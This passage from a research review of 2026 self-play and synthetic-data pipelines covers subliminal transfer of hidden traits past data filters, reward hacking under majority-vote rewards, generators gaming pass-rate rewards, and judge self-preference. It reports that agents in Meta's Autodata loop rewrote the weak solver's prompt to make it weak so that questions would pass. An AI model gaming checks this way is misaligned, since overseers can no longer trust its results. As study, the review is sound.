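The calculations so far assume that the generator chooses its answer before the solver begins. Repair breaks this assumption, because a generator that has seen the solver's answer may adopt it. If it does, the next match mostly shows that the solver gave the same answer twice.

In the worked example with independent errors, pass@4 leaves 242 pairs unmatched, of which 50 are correct and 192 are wrong. Suppose the generator replaces each reference answer in these pairs with the answer from one of the solver's failed attempts. On the 50 correct pairs, the new answer must be wrong, since it differs from a correct reference. On the 192 wrong pairs, suppose the new answer is right half of the time. Suppose also that the solver gives each new answer at least once in its next four attempts.

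All 1,000 pairs now pass. The adopted answers are right for 96 pairs and wrong for 146, and 8 wrong pairs had already passed, so 154 of the kept pairs are wrong. Adoption has raised the number of correct reference answers from 800 to 846, but the share of kept pairs that are wrong has gone from 1% to 15% because the filter no longer rejects anything. The match rate has risen from 76% to 100%, so the repair step would look like a great success if that were the only measure.

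This is an analysis of the risk in an extreme case, not a measurement. A generator that checks the retrieved pages before changing its answer would do better.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues is related to this problem but does not test it directly. A model answered a medical question, judged its own answer, and used the judgement to revise it, for five turns. Depending on the collection of questions, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the model approved them. It corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers. The model had made these errors itself, whereas a generator in a repair loop could adopt an error it had not made.

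A pipeline can easily detect when the generator has adopted the solver's answer by checking whether a new reference answer is the same as one the solver gave in an earlier round. It could then send those pairs to a different model, or to a solver with other sources, and leave the rest to the usual filter.

### Traits that answer checks miss

Training on entirely correct answers can still give a model an unwanted trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In the procedure set out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. A "student" model trained on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction, often names the cat as its favourite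 animal.

Checking final answers does not prevent a teacher model from passing its preferences on to students. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, had a teacher with a favourite animal write out its reasoning on school mathematics and common-sense questions. They discarded every solution that had a wrong final answer or named the animal, and had another model, GPT-4.1, remove subtler references. Students trained on what was left still picked up the preference, though it showed mainly when the test question asked for reasoning in the same format as the training data. The effect varied by animal in a news-summary task, where a preference for whales passed on almost every time and one for giraffes did not pass on at all.

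The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Egan and colleagues cite a theorem by Cloud's team that, in this case, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem doesn't cover how much of a particular trait a whole training run will transfer.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Much of the evidence comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model's weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artifact of LoRA. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and little when the test used a different system prompt from the training. In one run, a student named the wolf in 97.9% of its replies under the system prompt it had trained with, and in 13.0% without a system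 prompt. An untrained model did so in 8.9%.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank and found that tighter limits on how the weights could change made the transfer stronger. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Other ways of restricting the change, such as a penalty on large updates, also strengthened the effect, so LoRA is not the only cause. So did more unique training examples, which is a problem for pipelines built to produce data in bulk. They report each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, so these figures are close to the worst case.

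A trait can also outlast one round of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through chains of models, each trained on its predecessor's output. When a trait reached the first student, it usually faded slowly or held steady in later models. In the few runs where it grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated.

In a generator-solver loop, the risk of this kind of transfer depends on what the trained agent imitates. The risk is low in SAGE, because its Qwen agents learn from their own attempts at questions that a Gemini model wrote. It is much higher when an agent copies example solutions from a model with the same base.

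In reinforcement learning, the judge that scores the attempts may also pass on its preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained with GRPO on only its own outputs and a judge's scores acquired the judge's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on another model.

Egan and colleagues propose checking the weights instead of the text. They train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. The task-specific changes vary from dataset to dataset, while a trait should shift the weights in much the same direction every time. Removing that common direction suppressed the animal preferences and largely preserved performance on the tasks. So far they have tried this only on one 7-billion-parameter model, with preferences they had planted themselves.

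### When agreement is strong evidence

Agreement checks are popular partly because checking data by hand is slow. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 developers of generative AI and 10 specialists in its responsible use for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. People mostly checked generated data by looking over a few examples, and the developers struggled to extend this to large datasets. Automatic checks cost very little by comparison. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes test questions about data such as heart recordings and share prices. Generating and checking each accepted question template costs about $0.09.

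These checks also remove many ordinary mistakes. If the generator copies a date wrongly or answers from the wrong line of a table, a solver is unlikely to make the same error. In the worked example with independent errors, the filter removes 192 of 200 wrong pairs but also discards 50 of 800 correct ones.

Some pipelines compare scores across several solvers. Gwiazda and colleagues discard a template if weaker models score higher on it than stronger ones, which suggests a fault in the questions or their answers. They keep it if every model does badly, since it may just be hard. This avoids one of the main losses from pass@K filtering, the removal of hard but valid questions. The rule cannot detect mistakes that strong models make more often than weak ones, and the findings on accuracy and similarity suggest that such mistakes exist.

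The solver's independence from the generator usually matters more than the number of attempts. If a solver with a different search engine or document collection repeated only 15 of the generator's 200 errors instead of 60, the wrong share under pass@4 would fall from 8% to about 3%. Requiring three matches from the original solver would raise it to 19%. Running code to check the answer is even better when the question allows it.

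*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a more independent way to build a test set, in this case for a scientific facility. The pipeline uses the generator's draft answer only to clarify the question, then discards it and builds a new reference answer from documents that several separate search methods retrieve. A model could still misread a document at this stage, so the procedure also calls for at least two of the facility's experts to check a sample. The finished set has only 50 questions.

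A loop with just one model can still make its check somewhat more independent by asking a narrower question. In Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, a model answers the question again without seeing the original answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the picture. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without seeing either answer, and the method uses its observation to decide whether to keep the original answer. Models accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only re-answered the question. In the navigation school example, the equivalent would be to give a fresh copy the architect's page and ask only where the architect was born.

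People can check a small sample to see whether the generator and solver make errors independently or share them. In the worked example, a random sample of 100 pairs that passed the filter would contain about one wrong answer if errors were independent and about eight if the models shared 60 of them. The checkers would need to look up each answer themselves before seeing what either model had written.

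## Spring 2026: experiments on why self-generated training collapses

A filter that runs once can only let through errors already in the data. In self-play, the questions that pass the filter also train the models that write and answer the next batch, so errors can multiply. R-Zero's label accuracy had been falling for several rounds before its scores dropped in the fourth round. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers usually respond to such failures by redesigning the reward. They tested whether the data gate matters more.

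### Predicting what a program prints

Their system resembles Absolute Zero and trains one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both generator and solver. As generator, the model writes a short Python function, an input, and a predicted output. As solver, it predicts the function's output. The system runs the code to find the true output.

The solver makes 16 attempts at each task, under one of two rewards. The *grounded* reward compares each answer with the executed output:

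R = 1 if the answer equals the executed output, and 0 otherwise.

The *intrinsic* reward ignores the executed output and measures agreement among the attempts:

R = (number of the 16 attempts that give this answer) / 16.

If ten attempts answer 7 and six answer 9, each 7 earns 0.625 and each 9 earns 0.375, whichever is right.

The generator's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate over eight further attempts. An attempt passes if it matches the executed output, for a grounded generator, or the output the generator stated, for an intrinsic one.

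The gate applies two of Absolute Zero's checks: a program must run without errors and give the same output when run twice. With the gate off, any task in a readable format enters the training set.

Python has quirks that could cause a collapse by themselves. For instance, it can print the items of a set in a different order from run to run. Pu and colleagues therefore built a second version of the task in a small artificial language with 15 operators. Each expression takes two whole numbers and has exactly one whole number as its result. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 1), y) gives 5 when x = 3 and y = 5. The model had not seen this language before.

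### Seven runs

The table shows accuracy on test tasks after training.

| Gate | Generator's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | grounded | grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | grounded | intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | intrinsic | intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | grounded | grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | intrinsic | grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
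| Off | grounded | intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | intrinsic | intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

All three Python runs with the gate learned the task, including the one in which neither reward used the executed output. All four runs without the gate ended near zero. Pu and colleagues found the same split when they tested the models on predicting a program's input and on writing code.

The Python runs without a gate failed in two ways. Under the intrinsic reward, the solver's attempts converged on one answer whether or not it was right. Pu and colleagues tracked the solver's average intrinsic reward minus its true accuracy. Within about 200 steps this gap was close to 1, so the attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong.

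Under the grounded reward, the generator filled the training set with programs whose output depends on random ordering, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. A sensible prediction then counts as wrong whenever the recorded run printed something else. This seems to explain only part of the collapse, because an uninformative reward should leave accuracy near its starting point of 0.14. The solver must also have learned something harmful from the bad tasks.

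In the artificial language, only the runs with an intrinsic solver reward collapsed. An expression in that language can't have two different results, so a solver that trains on executed outputs is protected even without the gate. A solver that trains on agreement is still at risk, because its 16 attempts can agree on a wrong number. The test used 150 expressions, so each score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are well outside that margin, but the gains with the gate on, from 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63, could be due to chance.

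### How consensus drives out the right answer

*JURY-RL* (2026) shows that when GRPO rewards answers for matching the majority, the penalty for a different answer grows without limit as the majority approaches unanimity. If 15 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer, the right answer receives an advantage of −3.87 and the wrong ones receive +0.26 each. Once all 16 agree, training no longer changes the answer.

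*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small Qwen model trained on the majority vote of its own attempts until it answered "1" to practically every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of problems whose answer is actually 1. When the researchers stopped the reward from acting directly on the words of the final answer, training stayed close to a run with true labels.

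In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another small model trained on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Almost all of the majority answers it trained on were wrong from the start. Its attempts at each problem converged almost completely on one answer, and its accuracy fell to zero.

These competition problems are well-posed and have a single answer, so they would pass any reasonable gate. The broadest claim in *Survive or Collapse* is that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward tested, and these problems are a counterexample if that claim is read as a general rule. The outcome probably also depends on how often the majority answer is right at the start. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply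 with difficulty, and most self-play systems reward the generator for difficult questions.

Consensus training sometimes works, as in the two gated runs with an intrinsic solver. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the conditions for success unsettled and examines whether the errors in a batch of votes have a shared component. Scattered errors can partly cancel out when a model averages over many questions, but errors that all favour the same answer add up.

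### A truthful generator can speed up the collapse

In the Python task, with the gate off and an intrinsic solver, training the generator on executed outputs sped up the collapse. The run with this grounded generator reached false consensus in fewer steps than the run with an intrinsic one, although both ended near zero. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since one might expect grounding to slow the collapse.

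They attribute this to the grounded generator's cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts can agree more easily. The solver's reward depends only on agreement, so clean tasks bring it sooner to a state where all its attempts agree. The generator's information about the truth never reaches the solver. The generator's reward formula adds to the problem. When the solver is always wrong, p is zero for every task and the generator gets the maximum reward of 1 whatever it writes, so the reward doesn't push it to write different tasks.

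The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the evidence for the gate. It comes from comparing two training curves, and no experiment varied how clean the programs were. In the artificial language, the run with a grounded generator ended with higher accuracy (0.38 versus 0.18). With the gate on, a grounded generator did no harm in either task.

### A gate that leaks

Few real gates are perfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested partial ones. Programs that passed the check always entered the training set, and programs that failed it entered with probability ε, the leak rate, which ranged from 0 to 1 in seven steps. Both roles used intrinsic rewards.

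At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction tasks barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. Even this failure did not show in a broader average over several kinds of test, which was 0.329 at the 40% leak rate, slightly above its value before training, and fell below that value only at 70%.

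A developer who watched only the broad average would therefore have missed a complete failure on the training task. The gap gives an earlier warning, but measuring it requires true answers for at least a sample of the training tasks. Part of the early jump may come from the leaked programs, since a program with no stable output has no right answer for the solver to find.

Pu and colleagues compare their result with a theory of noisy checking on a fixed set of tasks. The theory predicts that training keeps helping as long as the checker accepts valid items more often than invalid ones, which it did here at every leak rate below 100%. They attribute the earlier collapse to the loop, in which bad tasks that enter the training set lead the generator to produce more bad tasks.

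They also trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then raised the leak rate to 5%. Accuracy kept pace with the strict run until step 400, then fell to 0.420 at step 450, when the strict run was at 0.674. This is odd because a 5% leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Large random variation between runs might explain the difference, and it would make the exact thresholds less certain.

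The strict gate prevented collapse but did not keep the model learning. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps and more slowly until step 440, mostly by practising old tasks, and then stopped. By the end, less than 1% of what the generator wrote entered the training set. A higher leak rate did not delay this. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing in tasks from outside.

### Valid tasks that teach little

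A task can pass a perfect check and still be useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play on theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve as many of 3,323 chosen problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, a generator wrote an easier related one for the solver to practise on.

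When its reward depended only on the solver's pass rate, the generator eventually drifted toward theorems with long conclusions made of statements joined by "or". Over 80% of its theorems had conclusions containing "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. Proving "A or B" requires proving only one of the two parts, so such a statement can look complicated without requiring a new idea. The solver had many more solvable problems to train on but solved fewer of the target problems.

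Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, which scores each generated theorem for relevance to the unsolved problem and for simple wording. Multiplying the generator's reward by this score kept the theorems similar to the originals. The projected limit on the share of problems solved was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference only a little larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty they give for the projection. Showing the generator an unsolved problem seems to have mattered more. When they removed both the unsolved problem and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems.

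The Guide is a frozen copy of the starting model, but people supplied much of its judgement. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long trial run, noted the flaws, and instructed the Guide to give lower scores to theorems with those flaws.

They also tried leaving the generator untrained, which rules out reward-driven drift. The solver soon learned to prove the kinds of theorem this generator wrote, so the generator produced fewer and fewer useful ones. SAGE's generator isn't trained either, and although it receives the solver's traces, it could reach the same limit over a long run.

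The solver can also deprive the generator of a training signal. With one common training method, the solver's attempts at a problem became nearly identical, so they either all passed or all failed. The generator received no reward in either case and stopped learning. This did not happen with a method that trained only on correct proofs of problems with a pass rate of at most one half.

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how much a set of tasks can teach, using *epiplexity*, an estimate of how much reusable structure a particular model can extract from data. They trained a model on the tasks and added up how much better it predicted each token after training than when it first saw that token. Trivial text is easy to predict from the start and random text stays hard, so both score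 low. In a loop modelled on Absolute Zero, epiplexity fluctuated widely instead of rising, while the solver weakened and the generator's tasks fell into a few patterns. Liu and colleagues caution that the measure is new and that a model can learn structure that doesn't help with the task.

### Repetition that word counts miss

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how a generator can avoid R-Zero's penalty for similar wording without writing anything new. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about cars and wheels, but both need the same equations. The penalty also compares questions only within a batch, so the generator can repeat ideas from earlier rounds. As training continued, the penalty fell while repetition rose both within rounds and between them.

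Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, traced when this happens by running a version of R-Zero for five rounds with two Qwen models. Overlap in wording and the share of questions unlike earlier ones stayed flat throughout, so they gave no warning. But the randomness of the generator's word choices, an estimate of how many distinct kinds of question it wrote, and epiplexity all showed that it had settled into a pattern by the second round. The questions had also become too easy. The system keeps only questions on which the solver's average score is between 0.3 and 0.7, but for the 8-billion-parameter model, the average across generated questions rose from 0.71 to 0.92 in one round.

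Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, bars the generator from using a random 15% or 25% of its tokens. The system draws a new selection for every batch and exempts the tokens needed for formatting. A template the generator uses frequently will often contain a barred token, so the generator has to word the question differently. The restriction applies both while the generator trains and while it writes questions for the solver.

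The table gives the solver's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, over three runs.

| Model | Before training | No dropout | 15% barred | 25% barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The stronger setting raised the larger model's accuracy by 4.4 points but hurt the smaller model. Most of the gain came from competition tests with only a few dozen questions each, but accuracy on MATH500, a larger set, fell from 69.9% to 68.1%. A separate experiment supports the claim that the questions themselves were better. Dineen and colleagues kept only the final-round questions whose answers a stronger model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. The model averaged 41.3% across seven tests when trained on questions written under dropout, and 38.2% when trained on ordinary ones.

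Greater variety did not make the reference answers more accurate. According to GPT-4.1-mini, the share of correct reference answers from the larger generator fell over five rounds from 81% to 38% without dropout, and from 62% to 32% with 25% dropout. Dropout did put more questions in the useful range of difficulty, 1,408 out of 8,000 compared with 510. But only 325 of the 1,408 had a correct answer, so more than three-quarters of the answers the solver trained on were wrong. Scores still rose, which is consistent with the unusual tolerance of Qwen models for wrong labels in mathematics.

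Many of the wrong answers were simple slips. In one question, John has 50 dollars and buys an ice cream for 10. The generator answered that he has 50 left, while all ten solver attempts gave 40. Dineen and colleagues write that such questions earn the generator the maximum reward. But under the formula in their paper, ten identical answers earn no reward, and the difficulty filter would remove the question. A loop with trace feedback could correct the answer instead.

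Other remedies reward varied content. Li and colleagues translate each question into a short program that omits names and story, and penalise programs that resemble those from earlier rounds. Their 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 52.6% on seven mathematics tests after five rounds, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) sorts questions into 128 groups by meaning and gives the generator a bonus for questions in neglected groups. This system beat five other self-play methods on six of seven tests. It uses about 12,500 human-written problems to define the groups, so it still relies on outside data.

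A later study suggests a way to decide when to stop training. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. By round 3 the difference was zero, so the new data contained almost nothing new. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. Four standard measures, including word variety and the spread of rewards, gave no clear signal. This check doesn't require known correct answers, but it measures only novelty, so a batch of new mistakes would also look novel.

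### No execution gate for documents

A question about the navigation school has no check equivalent to running a program twice. Even if the system opens the school's page twice and finds the same text, the generator may have misread the founding year, or the page may be wrong.

Parts of a gate do carry over. Software can confirm that a quoted sentence appears on the cited page and that the solver's search tool can return that page. A search for other schools that fit the description catches some ambiguous questions. Deciding whether the sentence supports the answer usually takes a model, which may misread it just as the generator did. Nobody knows how often such a gate leaks. The thresholds for Python don't apply here, because the programs that leaked there had unstable outputs or none at all, whereas a misread page gives a stable answer.

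Where no program can check an answer, some systems train a judge alongside the generator and solver. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train the judge on pairs of answers, assuming which is better from how the model produced each one. They rank the solver's answer above the generator's, because only the solver is trained to answer questions. They also rank an answer that the system assembles from smaller steps above one the solver gives in a single attempt. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the two methods they compared it with declined after two rounds.

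Either ranking may be wrong for a given pair. The first could often be wrong in a search loop, because the generator has already found the page with the answer and the solver may never reach it.

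## Summer 2026: from harder questions to questions that teach

A third round of repair made SAGE's questions slightly harder, but the agent trained on them did worse. In the summer of 2026, several groups stopped treating difficulty as the goal and looked for questions that a particular model could learn from.

### A manager, a generator, two solvers and a judge

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta in which a managing agent drafts training data, tests it, studies the results and tries again, much as a data scientist would. The tested version is called Agentic Self-Instruct. To produce computer science questions, it takes one research paper at a time and works in rounds.

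1. The manager asks the generator for a question. The generator reads the paper and writes some background, a question, a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of 10 to 15 weighted criteria for marking answers.
2. A quality checker reads the paper too. It rejects the question if the background gives away the answer, if the question tests only recall, or if the rubric is badly built.
3. The weak solver, which is the model that will later train on the questions, answers three times. It sees the background and the question but not the paper. A judge marks each answer against the rubric.
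4. If the weak solver's scores are low enough, the strong solver also answers three times.
5. If the scores miss the thresholds, the manager tells the generator what was wrong, and a new round begins.

Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, acts as manager, generator, checker and judge. The solvers are two Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters.

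The loop accepts a question if the strong solver averages at least 65%, the weak solver averages below 50%, and the gap between them is at least 20 percentage points. The manager's prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, sets the same minimum gap but somewhat different score limits. The weak solver may average up to 65%, with no attempt scoring zero or above 75%, and the strong solver must average at least 60% but less than 95%.

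When a computer science question fails, the generator must write an entirely new one from a different angle instead of repairing it. It first receives its earlier questions, sorted by fault and listed with their scores. This method falls halfway between resampling and trace feedback, because the generator starts afresh but has information about why its earlier attempts failed. In an example from Meta's *Autodata*, the April 2026 post that introduced the method, the first five questions about one paper failed. The loop accepted the sixth because the weak solver scored 48% on it and the strong solver scored 93%.

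### Computer science questions that were too easy

Kulikov and colleagues compared the loop with single-pass generation, in which the same generator reasons about the source and writes a question once. The table shows the two solvers' scores on the resulting questions for computer science and law.

| | Computer science, single pass | Computer science, loop | Law, single pass | Law, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
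| Weak solver's average | 0.677 | 0.458 | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Strong solver's average | 0.696 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.415 |
| Average rounds per accepted question | 1 | 6.59 | 1 | 4.98 |

On single-pass computer science questions, a small model did almost as well as one a hundred times its size. The generator's first attempt was usually a broad question about the paper's main idea, which a small model could answer plausibly. Of 880 failed rounds, 80% failed because the question was too easy and 13% because the strong solver couldn't answer it reliably. Later questions asked about particular steps of an algorithm or what happened when the researchers removed a component.

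The loop accepts a question only if the strong solver outscores the weak one by at least 20 points. Each solver gets only three attempts, so some questions might pass because the weak solver was unlucky, but this doesn't seem to have happened much. When the untrained weak solver answered 100 held-out questions from the loop, it averaged 0.366, lower than its 0.458 during selection. The paper doesn't report a similar retest for the strong solver.

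It is less clear what the gap measures. Neither solver sees the paper, so the larger model may do better on a question about the paper's findings because it has retained more of the research literature. A small model can't acquire that knowledge by training on other papers. Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that some questions and rubrics depended too much on specific experimental figures and too little on reasoning that would apply elsewhere.

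An agent can also widen the gap without improving the question. Kulikov and colleagues found agents changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. They restricted what the agents could do, but describe the problem as only partly solved.

They also had another agent rewrite the loop's instructions over 233 trials. On held-out papers, the share of generated questions that met the acceptance rule rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One new instruction tells the generator that a question is too easy if a solver could answer it without reading the source paper. Since the solvers never read that paper, this may push the generator further towards questions that test memory. They measured success by the loop's own acceptance rule and did not report training a model on questions generated with the rewritten instructions.

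### Legal questions that were too hard

The legal version starts from court opinions and other public legal documents. An extracting agent lists their facts and legal principles. The generator then invents a new client whose problem falls under the same principles, and writes the question in that client's voice.

Single-pass questions of this kind had a gap of 0.558, so most would have passed the computer science thresholds. But they were poor training material because the weak solver scored zero on four or five of its five attempts at many of them, which left GRPO little or nothing to learn from.

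Kulikov and colleagues therefore replaced the thresholds with a judge that examines the pattern of scores. It checks which criteria the weak solver met in each attempt, whether the strong solver met them, and whether the weak solver's results vary enough for GRPO. It then accepts the question or suggests a change, such as asking the solver to apply a rule step by step instead of reciting it. The generator revises the question with the judge's analysis and suggestion in its prompt. This is closer to SAGE's trace feedback, although the generator doesn't receive the attempts themselves.

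The generator could raise the weak solver's score by making the marking more lenient, but its instructions forbid this and the judge's instructions describe it as gaming. The average rubric shrank only slightly, from 18.6 criteria to 17.3, while the average question shrank from 1,569 characters to 900.

After the loop, the weak solver's average score had risen and the gap had narrowed. The standard deviation of the weak solver's scores on a question rose from 7.9 to 12.6 percentage points. The judge rated 52% of the accepted questions highly suitable for GRPO, compared with 4.8% of the single-pass ones, but it had also decided which questions to accept.

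### Training on the questions

Kulikov and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on equal numbers of single-pass and loop questions. For computer science, they used 1,300 of each and tested the models on 100 held-out questions from each source. On the loop questions, the model's score rose from 0.366 to 0.500 with single-pass data and to 0.632 with loop data. On the single-pass questions, it rose from 0.630 to 0.727 with single-pass data and to 0.774 with loop data. The second result is more persuasive because the model trained on loop data scored higher even on the kind of question the single-pass model had trained on.

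The loop's generator wrote both tests. Kimi-K2.6 also wrote the rubrics, gave the rewards during training and graded the final answers. There was no outside benchmark for computer science and no second grader.

The legal experiment had both. It used 2,800 questions from each source and tested the models on PRBench-Legal, a set of 500 questions with rubrics written by experts. Half of the questions form a harder subset. GPT-5 regraded the same answers to check Kimi's grades.

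| Model | All questions, GPT-5 | Harder half, GPT-5 | All questions, Kimi | Harder half, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| 4B, single-pass data | 0.377 | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.233 |
| 4B, loop data | 0.441 | 0.315 | 0.393 | 0.266 |
| 397B, no extra training | 0.404 | 0.277 | 0.358 | 0.226 |

Loop data gave the best result in every column. As graded by GPT-5, single-pass data accounted for about 60% of the total improvement on the full set, and the loop added the rest. The small model also outscored the large one, but the comparison is uneven because only the small model had trained for this kind of task. The loop was also aimed at this benchmark. The judge's instructions name PRBench-Legal as the target, and the generator's instructions describe its question style and give the two solvers' scores on it.

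The gains in scientific reasoning were much smaller. Answers here are either right or wrong, and the loop accepts a question if the weak solver gets at most one of four attempts right and the strong solver gets at least three. The single-pass method and the loop each supplied 9,000 training questions. On a mix of held-out questions from both, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.1% with single-pass data and 71.9% with loop data. On Principia Bench, an outside collection of 2,113 mathematics and physics problems, it rose from 50.4% to 51.1% with single-pass data and 51.5% with loop data. The loop's 0.4-point advantage may well be due to chance. The model trained on single-pass data was slightly more likely to solve a Principia Bench problem at least once in eight attempts.

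About half of the improvement came from fewer attempts being cut off, which had little to do with better reasoning. Before training, the model often reached its limit of 65,536 tokens without giving an answer. On the loop's own held-out questions, 945 attempts went from wrong to right after training on loop data, and 55% of those had previously been cut off. On Principia Bench, the share of attempts cut off fell from 17% to 2%, but accuracy rose by only one point, so most of the attempts that were no longer cut off must have been wrong anyway or offset by new errors.

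The acceptance rule may also have limited the gains, because it admits questions that the weak solver never gets right, and these give GRPO no signal. The legal judge was designed to reject such questions, but the scientific rule treats them as ideal.

### What the second solver adds

With two solvers, only the strong solver's agreement supports the reference answer. The weak solver's failure means either that the question is hard or that the reference answer is wrong.

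Suppose the generator has written a wrong answer and the loop applies the scientific rule. If the solvers almost never give that answer, the strong solver fails and the loop rejects the question. If both solvers give it 80% of the time, the weak solver appears to succeed, so the loop nearly always rejects the question as too easy. Without the weak solver, the loop would accept 82% of such errors. But if the strong solver gives the wrong answer 80% of the time and the weak solver gives it 10% of the time, the question passes 78% of the time. A question with a correct answer and the same match rates passes just as often.

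The rule therefore removes mistakes that models of every size make but keeps those that only strong models make. This gap is serious because studies of multiple-choice tests have found that more accurate models share more of their errors. In the worst case, the weak solver gives the right answer, the loop marks it wrong, and training then discourages the right answer.

*Autodata* is still less circular than SAGE, in which Gemini models filled every role, because its generator and strong solver come from different companies. But its two solvers come from the same family, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share more errors. In this design, using related solvers probably makes the loop reject good questions more than it makes it accept bad ones. If neither Qwen model can supply a fact that Kimi found in a paper, both fail and the loop discards a sound question.

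A solver from a third model family would provide a second independent check. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well the probability one model assigns to another model's answer reveals mistakes. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the gap in ability between the two models hardly mattered, and the best pairs were models of the same size from different families. On open-ended factual questions, a much stronger checker did better, because a model of similar size may be missing the same facts. *Autodata*'s questions are mostly open-ended, which is an argument for a checker that is both large and from another family.

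Kimi's several roles also create a risk of self-preference, which *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs unfairly, for instance by marking a criterion as met when it isn't. Rubrics don't seem to cure it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Hiding which model wrote an answer wouldn't help much either, since revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. In *Autodata*, Kimi marks Qwen's answers, so this bias can't inflate the scores directly. But it could make the quality checker too lenient towards questions and rubrics that Kimi wrote, although these studies tested answers, not questions.

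In the legal results, the advantage of loop data was slightly larger under GPT-5's grading (0.064) than under Kimi's (0.050). This rules out the explanation that the model had merely learned to score well with Kimi. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such checks, requiring three judges from different model families to agree unanimously. Neither kind of regrading shows whether the reference answers and rubrics in the training data were correct.

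### Questions that only look multi-hop

*SearchMaster*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the Chinese retailer JD, addresses search agents. It returns to self-play. One model acts as both generator and solver, and a frozen copy of the original model acts as checker. The model can search a local collection of about 15 million documents, open a page and find text on it.

A generator told to write a multi-hop question often writes one that a single document answers. Sometimes it never gets far from its starting document. Other times it reads several related documents but leaves the links between them out of the question. For example, if the generator found the steamer *Halden*, its captain and the navigation school, then asked only when the school opened, the solver would need one search step even though the generator had taken several.

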